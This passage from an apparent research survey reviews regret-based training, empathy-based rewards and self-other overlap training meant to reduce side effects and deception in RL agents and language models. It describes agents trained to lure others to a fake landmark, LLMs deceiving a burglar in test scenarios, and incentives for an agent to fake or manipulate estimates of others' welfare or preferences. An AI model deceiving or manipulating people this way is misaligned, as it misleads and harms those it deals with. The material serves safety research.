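Another experiment used 64 levers, one of which was correct. When the agent could see the answer, the reward was 1 for the correct lever and −1 for any other. When the answer was hidden, the rewards were 10 and −10. A random guess at a hidden answer has an average regret of about 19.7, while the worst possible choice with a visible answer has a regret of 2. The adversary trained the agent almost exclusively on hidden answers, and the agent then failed to pull the correct lever even when it could see the answer.

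These experiments used exact regret, so poor estimates didn't cause the stagnation. Beukman and colleagues suggest that imprecise estimates are one reason stagnation has rarely been a problem in earlier work, and they expect it to matter more as estimates improve. They designed their tests to produce irreducible regret, so the results don't show how often it occurs elsewhere.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues weaken their guarantee for agents with a limited view, allowing a loss in deployment of up to $\varepsilon + g$ instead of $\varepsilon$. Here $g$ is the smallest achievable worst-case regret minus the regret that is unavoidable in deployment. If deployment consists of ordinary mazes and the training levels include the T-mazes, $g$ is 1. The maximum reward in an ordinary maze is 0.9, so an agent that never moves would satisfy the guarantee.

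Beukman and colleagues' remedy, *ReMiDi*, trains the agent in rounds, starting with ordinary regret-based training. Each later round fixes the agent's behaviour in every situation it could encounter on the levels already chosen, removes levels that look the same, and minimizes the largest regret on the rest. ReMiDi solved the lever game perfectly when the answer was visible. On a walking task with a simulated four-legged robot, it scored 257, against −50 for standard regret-based training. However, the method requires knowing which situations are possible on each level, which is often impractical outside small test worlds.

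ReMiDi also does not change the behaviour from the first round. In the game that pays 10 or −8, the agent would still take the risky action five times in nine, because the regret there cannot be reduced.

The agent could remove the risk if it had a way to check the conditions first. If checking reduces its reward by 1, the agent can check and then take the better action, with a regret of 1 in either case. Under minimax regret, the agent would choose this over gambling as long as checking reduces its reward by less than about 4.4. Under the worst-case criterion, it would never check, because it would end up with −1 if conditions were bad, and the safe action guarantees 0.

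## Empathy as a reward for how others fare

Neither fear of its own losses nor regret over them gives a robot a reason to spare a vase that its reward leaves out. Some researchers try to prevent side effects of this kind by making the agent's reward or values depend on how others fare. (A different approach, which the next section covers, trains a network to have similar internal activity for itself and for others.)

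### Detecting, estimating and caring

People use "empathy" for at least three abilities: detecting that a user is upset, estimating how good or bad another's situation is, and giving that estimate weight in one's own decisions. An agent can have any of these without the others, but only the third gives it a reason to help.

Keerthana and Gupta (2025), in *Towards Emotionally Intelligent and Responsible Reinforcement Learning*, propose a system that detects moods, intended for mental health apps. Its state includes an estimate of the user's emotion, drawn from text, tone of voice or the user's own report. Its reward is

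$$w_{\text{eng}}\,r_{\text{eng}} + w_{\text{emo}}\,r_{\text{emo}} - w_{\text{safety}}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{safety violation}]$$

where $r_{\text{eng}}$ measures engagement and $r_{\text{emo}}$ measures how well the action suits the user's mood. A separate constraint limits the expected cost of inappropriate actions. Keerthana and Gupta outline a simulation but report no results. Their proposed measure of emotional alignment counts the steps on which the user's emotion and a score for the action have the same sign. A system could get a perfect score on this with a user who stays miserable throughout.

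In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) tested whether seeing another's need is enough to make an agent help. In their simplest world, based on an experiment with capuchin monkeys, one agent has food and its partner has none. Each agent's energy is high or low, and high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low at each step. The agent with food can eat, which restores its own energy, or pass the food, which restores its partner's. The episode ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps.

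The agent's *drive* $D$ measures how far it is from its preferred state, about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.0 when it is low. Its reward is the fall in its drive from one step to the next. An agent that always eats keeps its own drive low, so it loses nothing when its partner starves and the episode ends. Letting this agent observe its partner's energy made no difference, and it still almost never shared. It began to share when Yoshida and Man added the partner's drive to its own:

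$$D = D_{\text{self}} + 0.5\,D_{\text{partner}}$$

If the partner is low and the agent is high, passing the food now reduces the combined drive by about 1.47. The agent takes a 10% risk of going low itself, which raises its expected drive by only 0.29.

When an agent with the combined drive could not see its partner's energy, it passed food constantly as a precaution. When it could see the partner's energy, it passed food mainly when the partner needed it. Yoshida and Man found the same pattern in two worlds where the agents could move, and they ran each condition 20 times in the two simpler worlds. Seeing the partner's energy made the help more efficient, but agents did not help at all unless their drive gave weight to that energy.

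### Changing places with a cat

In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019) introduced Empathic DQN, an early algorithm that both estimates how others fare and gives weight to it. They based it loosely on the golden rule, "Do unto others as you would have them do unto you", and intended it to reduce side effects that harm others.

The agent learns an ordinary Q-function from its own rewards. After each move, the algorithm also constructs an imaginary state $s'_{\text{swap}}$ in which the agent and the other have changed places. The agent's own Q-function assigns a value to that state, which serves as the estimate of how the other is doing. A second network, $Q_{\text{emp}}$, learns a mixture of the two values and chooses the actions. Its target is

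$$y_{\text{emp}} = \beta\,\bigl[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\bigr] + (1-\beta)\,\gamma \max_{a'} Q(s'_{\text{swap}},a')$$

The parameter $\beta$ is the agent's selfishness. At 1 the agent is an ordinary DQN, and at 0 it considers only the other.

In the first test, a robot shared a small grid with a cat that moved at random. When the two collided, whichever had been above or to the right harmed the other. A harmed cat left the grid, while the episode ended if the robot was harmed. The robot earned a reward of 1 for every step it survived, up to 500, and had no penalty for harming the cat.

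Suppose the discount is 0.9 and the robot can move to the cell just above the cat, where it threatens the cat and is safe itself. It values being there at 9 and would value being in the cat's position at 4. If it moves away, it values both positions at 8. A selfish robot prefers to threaten the cat, because the target for doing so is 9.1, compared with 8.2 for moving away. With $\beta = 0.5$, the targets are 6.35 for threatening the cat and 7.7 for moving away, so the robot leaves the cat alone.

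The less selfish the robots were, the less often they harmed the cat. They also learned more slowly and survived for less time, because the cat was the only danger in the grid and a selfish robot could remove it. The less selfish robots did eventually learn to survive without harming the cat. A fear analogue could make harm to the cat more likely, because a robot with a good forecast of its own injuries would have even more reason to get rid of it.

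In the second test, a robot and a randomly moving human shared a grid with nine batteries. For each, the first battery was worth 1, the second 0.9, the third 0.8 and so on. Bussmann and colleagues measured equality as twice the smaller total value divided by the sum of both totals. If the robot takes six batteries and the human three, their totals are 4.5 and 2.7, and equality is 0.75. Equality was highest at a selfishness of 0.5. At 0.25, the robot took fewer batteries than the human.

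Bussmann and colleagues averaged every result over five runs. They also trained ordinary DQNs with hand-written rewards, which deducted 100 for harming the cat or multiplied the battery reward by the current equality. The deduction also reduced harm to the cat, so empathy was not necessary in that test. With empathy, the designer may not have to list each harm beforehand, but neither test included a harm or benefit that the robot could not experience itself.

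The designers also hand-coded much of the empathy. The program identified the other agent for the robot and constructed the view from that agent's position, even when the cat was outside the five-by-five area the robot could see. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) aims to replace some of this with learning, by having a system infer from observation alone which objects are agents and what they are trying to do.

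The target is also weak because both terms use the selfish Q-function, so the robot applies empathy only to its next move and assumes it will act selfishly afterwards. The robot also learned its values alongside a cat that wandered at random. When it imagines being the cat, it in effect imagines a robot that wanders at random, so it could greatly underestimate the danger from a robot that pursues a goal.

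### When the other wants something else

The golden rule fails when the other has different wants. Bussmann and colleagues point out that a robot may receive a reward for plugging itself into a wall, which would do nothing for a cat. Suppose the robot values being at its charger at 10 and lying on a warm mat at 0, while the cat loves the mat and has no use for the charger. Carrying the cat to the charger costs the robot 2. Ignoring discounting, the robot will do this if

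$$(1-\beta) \times 10 > \beta \times 2$$

which holds for any selfishness below about 0.83. A very selfish robot leaves the cat on its mat, and a caring one keeps moving it to the charger. More empathy makes the cat worse off.

One fix is for the robot to empathize only with harms. Bussmann and colleagues call this the silver rule: do not do to others what you would not want done to you. The robot then has no reason to carry the cat anywhere, because it doesn't consider lying on the mat harmful. But it still has no concern for harms it can't suffer itself, so a robot that never needs food may shut the cat out of the kitchen.

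Bussmann and colleagues also suggest letting the other agent signal when something very bad has happened to it. If a cat on the way to the charger yowled, the robot would learn that its estimate was wrong. But this correction comes only after the harm, which is too late if the harm is catastrophic.

A third repair is to learn the other's preferences from its behaviour, a method called *inverse reinforcement learning*. In *Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Senadeera, Karimpanal and colleagues (2022) infer the other agent's reward $\hat{R}$ and train on

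$$R_{\text{symp}} = \beta_t R + (1-\beta_t)\,L\,\hat{R}$$

where $L$ scales the inferred rewards so that their total size matches the agent's own. The selfishness $\beta_t$ varies with the situation. It approaches 1 when an action leaves the other with much better prospects than the agent, and 0 when it leaves the other with much worse ones. This should prevent the agent from, for example, letting a predator eat it because the predator would enjoy the meal.

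Behaviour is ambiguous evidence of what someone wants. A cat that walks from the kitchen to the mat may like the mat or dislike the kitchen. The same group later found that misreading behaviour can remove the protection altogether. In a game where a robot could earn points by harming another agent, the 2022 method failed to infer that the other agent minded being harmed, and the robot harmed it about as often as a selfish robot did. In *EMOTE*, Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues (2023) suspect that the scaling caused this. The method had inferred large rewards and penalties for trivial events, so matching the total size left little weight for the harm.

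Their alternative, EMOTE, combines learned preferences with the golden rule. In their example, someone who loves chocolate and dislikes liquorice can understand a friend's pleasure in liquorice by imagining that the friend is eating chocolate. EMOTE trains a network to change the other agent's situation as little as possible while making the agent's own best action match what the other agent did. The agent's Q-function then estimates the value of the altered situation. In the cat's case, the network might turn the mat into a charger, so the robot would value the cat staying there.

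EMOTE correctly inferred that the other agent strongly disliked being harmed in both games that included harm. Its agents harmed the other agent less often than selfish agents and those using the 2022 method did. Handwritten rules for altering the situations reduced harm further. The later published version of *EMOTE* states its main assumption that everything one agent values has a counterpart that the other values to a similar degree. The method would therefore miss any want that has no counterpart in the learning agent's own experience.

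### Valuing the futures of others directly

An agent that already has estimates of what others want doesn't need to imagine changing places. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, give the agent a set of possible value functions for the others, each with a probability. A value function $V(s)$ is the return that someone can expect from state $s$ onwards. During its task the agent receives $\alpha_1 r$, its own reward times a weight. On the last step, which leaves the world in state $s'$ for others to use, it receives

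$$\alpha_1 r + \gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_V P(V)\,V(s')$$

The weight $\alpha_2$ sets how much the agent's reward depends on how others fare. When several agents act at once, a related formula adds a weighted share of their expected rewards at every step.

They tested this simultaneous version in a grid world where two agents each had to make a box in a factory with only one key. The second agent followed fixed rules.

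| Weight on the second agent | First agent's return | Second agent's return | First agent's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | Leaves with the key |
| 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | Returns the key on the way out |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | Lets the second agent use the key first |

The first agent loses 1 by returning the key and spares the second a loss of 90, so it will return the key if it gives the second agent's outcome a weight of just over 1/90. A very small amount of care can therefore prevent a large harm when the agent loses little by avoiding it. If the first agent lets the second go first, it loses 8 and the second gains 8, so it does this only if it cares more about the other agent than about itself.

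The agent's behavior also depends on the choice of formula. In another example, an agent plays with a doll and then leaves it for others. An agent that maximizes their average value leaves the doll near most of them, while one that maximizes the lowest value leaves it closer to whoever is furthest away. A harms-only formula replaces $V(s')$ with the smaller of $V(s')$ and $V(s_0)$, the value in the initial state, so the agent gains nothing by making anyone better off than at the start. With this formula, the agent leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make one of the others worse off.

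An agent that cares about one person can make another worse off. In a third example, the shortest path to an exit crosses a garden, and the owner loses 20 whenever someone walks through. The agent walks around the garden if it gives the owner a weight of 1. If the weight is 10, it gives up 50 to build a fence, which forces a third agent to take the longer route too.

The formula for the last step also gives some agents a reason never to finish. Suppose each step costs 1, the discount is 0.9, both weights are 1 and others can expect a return of −50 once the agent stops. Stopping now gives $-1 - 0.9 \times 50 = -46$, while continuing forever gives −10. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this can't happen if there is no discounting, every step has a negative reward and the agent can always reach an end.

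They don't address how the agent would get realistic value functions for other people. They also note that different agents' rewards may be on scales that can't be compared, and that someone could set the weights to make an agent harm others deliberately.

### Breaking a vat to save a child

Someone who cares about both people and property sometimes has to damage property to save a person. In a Chinese story, the young Sima Guang smashes a large water vat to save a child who has fallen in. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) turned the story into six small grid worlds in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 per step. It receives no reward for rescuing people and no penalty for smashing vats.

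Their method, *considerate self-imagination*, gives the agent $N$ extra value functions $Q_i$, each for a different randomly generated reward. An agent stuck in a vat can collect only the rewards available there, while a free agent can go wherever the rewards are highest. Being free therefore has a higher value under almost any random reward. The method compares each action $a$ with doing nothing, $\varnothing$. The side effect penalty averages the losses in the agent's own position:

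$$R_{\text{side}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl|\min\bigl(0,\; Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\bigr)\bigr|$$

The empathy incentive averages all changes, good and bad, in the other's position $s^{\text{other}}$:

$$R_{\text{emp}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl(Q_i(s^{\text{other}},a) - Q_i(s^{\text{other}},\varnothing)\bigr)$$

With weights $\mu$ and $\nu$, the total reward is

$$R_{\text{total}} = \frac{R_{\text{env}} - \mu R_{\text{side}} + \nu R_{\text{emp}}}{(\mu+\nu)/2}$$

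The table shows results from four of the worlds, as percentages over the last 100 training episodes.

| World and measure | Task reward only | With side effect penalty | With empathy incentive | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty vat on the direct route: vats intact | 3.8 | 99.5 | 0.7 | 99.2 |
| C-shaped layout, vats empty: vats intact | 49.9 | 66.6 | 49.7 | 66.6 |
| Person in a vat off the route: people rescued | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
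| Rescue that requires a detour: people rescued | 3.5 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 |
| Rescue that requires a detour: vats intact | 97.3 | 100.0 | 56.1 | 51.9 |

The empathy incentive produced the rescues, and the penalty protected empty vats when nobody was trapped, though the agent still broke a third of the vats in the empty C-shaped world. The penalty did not protect more vats during a rescue. In the detour world, slightly fewer vats survived with both terms than with the empathy incentive alone. The weights on the two terms also had to be large enough, because when both were 1, the penalty could be too small to stop the agent from smashing an empty vat to take a shortcut.

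Tong and colleagues also tested Empathic DQN. It rescued people when their vat was close to the shortest route but did poorly when the rescue required a detour.

Random rewards make the method less dependent on the agent's own task, so this agent would not be especially likely to carry a cat to a charger. But the method assumes that everyone is better off with more freedom to move, so the agent might smash a vat in which a cat was sleeping happily. The tests also made empathy easy to learn, because the agent could see the whole grid and could get trapped in a vat itself. The update for $Q_i$ never lowers an estimate, so in a world with some randomness, a single lucky escape could permanently make vats look harmless.

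### Groups that share and groups that fight

The experiments so far had one learner, or learners working in pairs. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) trained groups of agents in three games where selfish behaviour leaves everyone worse off. Each agent learned a model of its own reward and applied it to what it saw others do, to estimate what it would have earned in their place. It used these estimates in a *social preference*, a term that makes its learning depend on how the others fare.

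A benevolent agent receives a bonus proportional to the others' average outcome. An agent with *inequity aversion* dislikes differences, and its social term is

$$-\frac{a}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\max(x_j-x_i,\,0)\;-\;\frac{b}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\max(x_i-x_j,\,0)$$

where $n$ is the number of agents, $x_i$ is the agent's own recent outcome, $a$ is its dislike of being behind and $b$ its dislike of being ahead.

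In all three games, the best agents using estimates of each other's rewards produced more than agents with no social preference, over eight runs with random seeds that Mohamed and colleagues hadn't used for tuning. But a group could produce a lot while some of its agents did badly. In Clean Up, five agents eat apples that grow only if someone cleans a river. Benevolent agents that could see each other's true rewards collected 1,530 apples in total, but the poorest got none, and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. Inequity-averse agents using estimates collected about 12% fewer apples but shared the apples and the work almost equally.

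The researchers also tested the golden rule problem by making apples worth twice as much to two of the five agents. No group gave those two more apples, even when its members could see the true rewards. The experiment therefore can't show whether assuming that others share its values would mislead an agent that was willing to act on differences in what others value.

When they could see only part of the map, the inequity-averse agents in Clean Up collected nothing. Their reward estimates were still accurate, with a correlation of at least 0.98 with the true rewards. The failure came from a second component, which used the agent's own value function to estimate the other agent's future rewards from the other's position. Adding that component to agents with true rewards also reduced their harvest to zero. Empathic DQN uses the same method but avoids part of the problem because its robot can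 always see the area around the cat.

Inequity aversion can also give agents a reason to attack. In Commons Harvest, an agent can fire a beam that lowers its own reward by 1 and its target's by 50. Suppose two agents have recent outcomes of 10 and 60, and the one with 10 weights its dislike of being behind at $a = 0.1$. Its penalty for being behind is 5. If it fires, the outcomes become 9 and 10 and the penalty falls to 0.1, so it gains 3.9 after subtracting the 1 it loses by firing. Inequity-averse agents given others' true rewards ended up either firing at each other or hardly harvesting, with an average group return of −1,935. Agents that used estimates of those rewards kept harvesting, but Mohamed and colleagues had selected a weaker dislike of being behind for them.

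### Changing the estimate or the person

A purely benevolent agent gains nothing by making a richer neighbour poor. But its reward depends on an estimate of others' welfare, and it may find ways to raise that estimate without helping anyone.

In a later experiment by Yoshida and Man, the agent could no longer see its partner's energy directly. Each agent displayed an "expression", a list of five numbers that depended on its energy. The agent learned to work out its own energy from its own expression, then applied the same rule to its partner's, which worked because both agents' expressions depended on energy in the same way. In the world where the agent had to carry food along a corridor, the pair survived for about 2,800 steps when the agent's reward depended on its partner's energy, and about 340 when the agent could infer its partner's need but wasn't rewarded for meeting it.

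In that world the drive is the square of the energy level, with 0 as the ideal, and the reward is 100 times the fall in drive. If the partner's energy is −0.6, a meal raises it to −0.5 and lowers the partner's drive from 0.36 to 0.25. At a weight of 0.5, the agent earns 5.5. If the agent could instead cover its partner's face with a mask that made the energy look like 0, the estimated drive would fall from 0.36 to 0, and the agent would earn 18 while its partner starved. The experiment did not test for this because the agents couldn't alter each other's expressions.

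Mohamed and colleagues treat the reward model's estimates of how well others are doing as constants when calculating the social term's effect on learning, so that term can't directly train the model to overestimate. The agent can still learn to seek situations in which the model is wrong.

An agent can also raise its score under the formula by changing what the other party wants. In the garden example, the agent spent 50 on a fence because the owner minded people walking through. Suppose that for 10 it could instead get the owner to stop caring about the garden, and that it then updated its estimate of the owner's preferences. Nobody would then lose anything when people crossed the garden, so the agent would prefer this to the fence. The formula gives the same score whether the agent persuaded the owner honestly, lied or used a sedative.

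Learning preferences from behaviour doesn't remove this incentive, because the owner's later behaviour would show that the garden no longer mattered to them. A rule that counts only harms doesn't remove it either if the agent judges harm by the owner's new preferences. If the owner still objected, their feedback could reveal the mistake, but the agent would then have a reason to keep the complaint from reaching it.

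## Empathy as similar representations of self and other

In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024), Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues trained networks to have similar internal activity when processing information about themselves and about others, a similarity they call *self-other overlap*. Their immediate aim was to reduce deception, but they also proposed the method as a form of empathy. It does not depend on estimating others' welfare, so the agent has no estimate to inflate.

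The hypothesis is that deception depends on representing oneself and others differently. Suppose an agent knows that an espresso machine is in the dining room, and a burglar asks where it is. If the agent wanted the machine for itself, it would go to the dining room. To send the burglar to the bedroom instead, it has to process the question differently because the answer is for someone else. If training makes the network's activity nearly the same in both cases, its answers should be nearly the same too. The agent should then be less likely to deceive others, because it seldom has a reason to mislead itself.

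### What the brain studies support

The idea comes from research on human empathy. According to Carauleanu and colleagues, people who perform extreme acts of altruism show greater overlap between representations of self and other in the anterior insula, a brain region involved in empathy. People with psychopathic traits show less overlap in response to pain. Other studies found that altruists lie less when a lie would harm someone, and that people with psychopathic traits are more likely to deceive.

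These are correlations from separate studies. As Carauleanu and colleagues describe them, none tested whether increasing the overlap in people's brains made them lie less. The brain studies also measured responses to pain and distress, whereas the language model experiments concerned who wanted to steal an object. Someone who shares another's pain may avoid harmful lies simply because they avoid harm, which would tell us little about lies in general.

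Similar doubts apply to mirror neurons, cells that fire both when an animal acts and when it watches another do the same. In *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, Wyrick (2025) found shared activity of this kind in small networks trained on a cooperative game, but acknowledges that mirror neurons cannot be fully linked to ethics while scientific questions remain unresolved. Wyrick also notes that feeling another's pain can produce favouritism, or lead people to relieve their own discomfort instead of helping.

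### Training on pairs of inputs

The method runs the network twice, once on an input about itself and once on a matching input about someone else. It records the activity of $n$ units each time and calculates the average squared difference:

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(a_i^{\text{self}} - a_i^{\text{other}}\bigr)^2$$

Training then adjusts the network's weights to reduce $D$. If two units have activities of 0.9 and 0.2 for the first input and 0.5 and 0.6 for the second, $D$ is 0.16. If both inputs produced activities of 0.7 and 0.4 after training, $D$ would be zero.

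The formula is symmetric in the two inputs, so it does not favour honesty. A network could also reduce $D$ by processing questions about itself the way it processes questions about the burglar. The method therefore relies on the network answering itself honestly and on training to extend that honesty to its answers to others.

A network could also reduce $D$ without representing self and other more similarly. If every activity in the example halved, $D$ would fall to 0.04, but the two patterns would differ as much as before in proportion to their size. A network with no activity at all would have perfect overlap and be useless. In their reinforcement learning experiment, Carauleanu and colleagues guarded against this with a second term that kept the agent's behaviour close to what it had been before. They compare this term to the penalty in RLHF that keeps a language model's outputs close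 to those of the original model.

### Two agents and two landmarks

In that experiment, a blue agent and a red agent moved around a space with two landmarks, a goal and a fake. Both agents earned reward for approaching the goal. Only the blue agent could tell which landmark was the goal, and the red agent tended to follow it. If the red agent reached the fake landmark, it got stuck there.

Carauleanu and colleagues first trained two versions of the blue agent for 40,000 episodes each. The honest version earned reward only for approaching the goal, so it went straight there. The deceptive version also earned reward when the red agent was near the fake landmark, so it learned to lure the red agent there before going to the goal.

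They then trained the deceptive version for another 10,000 episodes with the overlap term, while continuing to reward it for trapping the red agent. Whenever the red agent was out of view, the program recorded the blue agent's activity, inserted the red agent into its view and recorded the activity again. The full training loss was

$$\text{MSE}(A_{\text{self}},\,A_{\text{other}}) + \text{MSE}(v_{\text{current}},\,v_{\text{baseline}})$$

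where MSE is the average squared difference, $A$ is the activity of the network's two hidden layers, and $v$ is the agent's velocity. The second term compares the agent's current velocity with that of the original deceptive agent in the same situation.

To measure deception, Carauleanu and colleagues counted moves towards the fake landmark while the red agent was in view. A move counted only if its speed in that direction exceeded a threshold and the two landmarks lay in sufficiently different directions. For example, a fast move would count if the goal were at a right angle to the fake landmark, but not if the goal lay just behind it. Across most thresholds and eight random seeds, the fine-tuned agent made fewer deceptive moves than the deceptive version and behaved much more like the honest one.

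So an overlap term can overcome a reward for deception, at least in this setting, but there is a simpler explanation than empathy. The "self" and "other" inputs differed only in whether the red agent was in view, which affects two of the ten numbers the blue agent observes. The network calculates the blue agent's velocity from its last hidden layer, so if the hidden activity is the same in both cases, the velocity must be too. An agent with perfect overlap would therefore move as though the red agent weren't there, and so couldn't lure it anywhere. A designer could get the same effect by setting those two numbers to zero, but the experiment did not test this.

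The second term also appears to favour honesty. If, as the description suggests, the program calculated this term when the red agent was out of view, it preserved the agent's behaviour when there was nobody to deceive. If the term had also preserved the agent's behaviour when the red agent was in view, it would have preserved the deception.

The experiment also did not vary the reward. The overlap term and the reward push the network in opposite directions, much as a fear penalty and a reward for risk do, so a larger reward for trapping the red agent might have outweighed the overlap term.

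### Telling a deceptive agent from an honest one

Carauleanu and colleagues also proposed using overlap to detect deception, since it might be harder to fake than behaviour. The honest agent had the higher average overlap, which let them tell the agents apart with 94% accuracy when they averaged over 100 to 500 episodes per random seed, and with 100% accuracy over longer runs.

The longest runs used 1,500 seeds. Training a single agent took 80 minutes, so the seeds were presumably new starting positions for the same two agents. If so, the result shows that the measure reliably separates one deceptive agent from one honest agent, but it is much weaker evidence about other agents.

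The measure may also detect any attention to the other agent, whether or not the purpose is deceptive. The honest agent had no reason to react to the red agent. A third agent could be rewarded for guiding the red agent to the goal and have to slow down whenever the red agent fell behind. The guide's activity would change when the red agent came into view, so the guide could have low overlap and look deceptive. Testing such a guide would show whether the measure can distinguish helping from luring.

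### Burglar Bob

In the text scenario used for the language model experiments, the model is in a house with a burglar named Bob. Only the model knows which of two rooms contains an expensive object and which contains a cheap one. Both have the goal of stealing the expensive object, and Bob asks the model where it is. Recommending the room with the cheap object counts as deception.

Carauleanu and colleagues wrote three pairs of training prompts. In one pair, the first prompt said that "you" had the goal of stealing an item and asked which room you would suggest to yourself. The second replaced "you" and "yourself" with "Bob". They trained each model with five random seeds to reduce the difference in one layer's activity between the paired prompts, then tested each trained model on 250 examples with new rooms and objects.

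The table shows results before and after this training. The seven variants changed Bob's name, the wording of the goal or the wording of the question, alone or in combination. MT-Bench is a general test of ability, scored out of 10.

| Measure | Mistral, 7 billion parameters | Gemma 2, 27 billion | CalmeRys, 78 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers, main scenario | 73.6% → 17.3% | 100% → 9.4% | 100% → 2.7% |
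| Deceptive answers, average of seven variants | 56.7% → 12.4% | 98.4% → 9.9% | 100% → 0.8% |
| Deceptive answers, Escape Room | 98.8% → 59.2% | 98.8% → 6.6% | 100% → 0.5% |
| Deceptive answers, Treasure Hunt | 100% → 99.7% | 100% → 0% | 99.6% → 0% |
| MT-Bench score | 7.26 → 7.30 | 8.81 → 8.40 | 8.96 → 8.50 |

These are large reductions, and the two larger models also became honest in Escape Room and Treasure Hunt, whose stories differed from the training prompts. Mistral's failure in Treasure Hunt shows that the effect can be narrow. In that scenario, the model and Bob are looking for treasure and Bob asks for a hint, which is a small change from the burglary scenario.

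Carauleanu and colleagues report that the larger models improved most, but the three models also came from different families, and the learning rate for the two larger ones was nine times the rate for Mistral. Mistral might have done better in Treasure Hunt with stronger training.

The baseline deception rate also depends on details of the test. A workshop version of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* reports that Mistral's rate fell from 95.2% to 15.9%, so it started more than 20 points higher than in the longer version. There, Mistral deceived Bob more often than chance only after Carauleanu and colleagues told it to begin its answer with "I would".

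The only alternative they tested was prompting the model to be honest to Bob, which had almost no effect on any model. They did not compare overlap training with ordinary fine-tuning on honest answers, so it is hard to know whether matching internal activity has any advantage over training a model to name the right room.

### Did overlap reduce the deception?

If greater overlap caused the honesty, $D$ should fall wherever deception falls. Carauleanu and colleagues first measured $D$ across the models' MLP layers, which process each word's representation separately. It fell from 0.107 to 0.078 in Mistral and from 0.593 to 0.315 in CalmeRys, but stayed at 0.527 in Gemma, although deception there had fallen by 91%.

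They then measured Gemma's attention layers, which combine information from different words, and found a fall from 11 to 7.67. The training had targeted an attention layer, so this was a reasonable place to look, but it also means the fall mainly shows that the training did what it was designed to do. Choosing a second measure after the first has failed also makes it easier to find support for a hypothesis.

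Even in the other two models, the falls could have come from all the activity shrinking, by about 15% in Mistral or 27% in CalmeRys, without the patterns becoming any more alike in shape. A measure that ignores the overall size of the activity would rule this out.

A better test of the hypothesis would be to train another copy of each model on pairs of prompts that don't involve the self, such as one about Bob and one about Alice. If deception fell just as much, self-other overlap would not be the cause. Carauleanu and colleagues did not run this control.

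### Honest, or giving the same answer to everyone?

The prompts train the model to process a suggestion to Bob the same way it processes a suggestion to itself. In the burglar scenario, the honest answer to Bob is the room with the expensive object, which is also the room the model would choose for itself. A model could therefore appear honest because it names the room it would choose.

Two sample answers from Mistral suggest that it had not acquired a general concern for the truth. Before training, it said that it would send Bob to the bedroom to mislead him. Afterwards it correctly named the dining room, where the espresso machine was, but made up an explanation: "The plastic fork in the bedroom is a decoy to mislead others." In the other example, it made up the same story about a pencil sharpener.

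Carauleanu and colleagues used a scenario called Perspectives to check whether the models could still tell themselves from Bob. The model finds an object in one room, while Bob finds the same kind of object in another and mentions it. The model has to say where Bob thinks the object is. Mistral and Gemma still answered correctly every time after training, and CalmeRys did so 95.2% of the time.

This shows that the models had not completely merged Bob's perspective with their own. However, the scenario states which room Bob explored, so a model can find the answer in the text without working out a belief that differs from the facts. Bob's belief is also true, whereas deception involves giving someone a false one.

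In all ten published deception scenarios, Bob wants the same object as the model, so a rule of always naming the room with that object would produce no deceptive answers. A better test would have Bob want a different object. Suppose the model wants the espresso machine, which is in the dining room, and Bob asks where to find the plastic fork, which is in the bedroom. An honest model would say the bedroom, while one that treats Bob's question as its own would say the dining room.

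### Differences worth keeping

This is the golden rule problem from Empathic DQN in another form. A person who asks a household robot for a sandwich doesn't want it to act as though it were hungry itself. A useful assistant has to keep its user's wants, knowledge and permissions separate from its own, and it would need some of the same distinctions to deceive someone.

*Mine or Yours?* (Xu, 2026) shows that a language model can mistake another model's priorities for its own. Xu gave two copies of the same model different priorities for choosing a delivery service, such as speed and reliability, and let one copy, the receiver, read the other's stored internal activity. When that activity occupied the same positions as the receiver's own, the receiver named the other copy's priority as its own in about 49% of answers, for both models tested. It never did so without access to the other copy's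 activity. An assistant negotiating for one customer could similarly adopt the other side's priorities and report them as its customer's.

Xu did not use overlap training, so the experiment doesn't show that overlap causes such errors, but it does show why one question about Bob is too weak a check. When Xu moved the stored activity to a different position, one model made the mistake in only 5% of answers. But that model also became less likely to say the priority belonged to its partner, so it had not become better at telling the two apart. A thorough test of overlap training would include separate questions about what the model wants, what Bob wants and what each of them knows.

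Carauleanu and colleagues expect a term that preserves performance to protect useful distinctions. They used one in the landmark experiment, but with the language models they relied instead on changing a single layer with narrowly chosen prompts. But a term that preserves performance protects whatever improves performance in the situations it covers, including the distinctions needed for deception if deception improves performance there.

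*Artificial Empathy* criticises the method as "primarily intuition-driven" and dependent on correctly identifying where a network represents self and other. Carauleanu and colleagues say the method needs little such knowledge because it relies on pairs of prompts, and they regard this as an advantage. But a prompt that says "you" may activate the model's representation of a character in a story. They suggest using the labels that mark the assistant's and user's turns in a conversation, which might affect the model's behaviour more widely.

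Other researchers have altered internal activity to reduce deception without using the idea of empathy. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) calculates an "honesty direction" from the average difference between honest and deceptive runs and adds it to an agent's activity, much as researchers add the emotion vectors in the next section. Honest outcomes rose from 50.0% to 71.6%. Of 216 deceptive runs, 121 became honest, but 13 of 48 honest runs became deceptive. This method needs examples of deception, whereas overlap training needs only matched prompts. No one appears to have compared the two methods on the same models and tasks.

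### What remains untested

No independent replication of the 2024 experiments appears to exist, and in mid-2026 the summary page by Carauleanu and colleagues still listed only the original results. They state there that they do not claim the findings extend to all forms of deception or to real-world use. The three language models are now far less capable than the best available, and the scenario gave them the goal of keeping the object from Bob. The results therefore don't show what overlap training would do to a capable model that had acquired its own reasons to deceive its developers.

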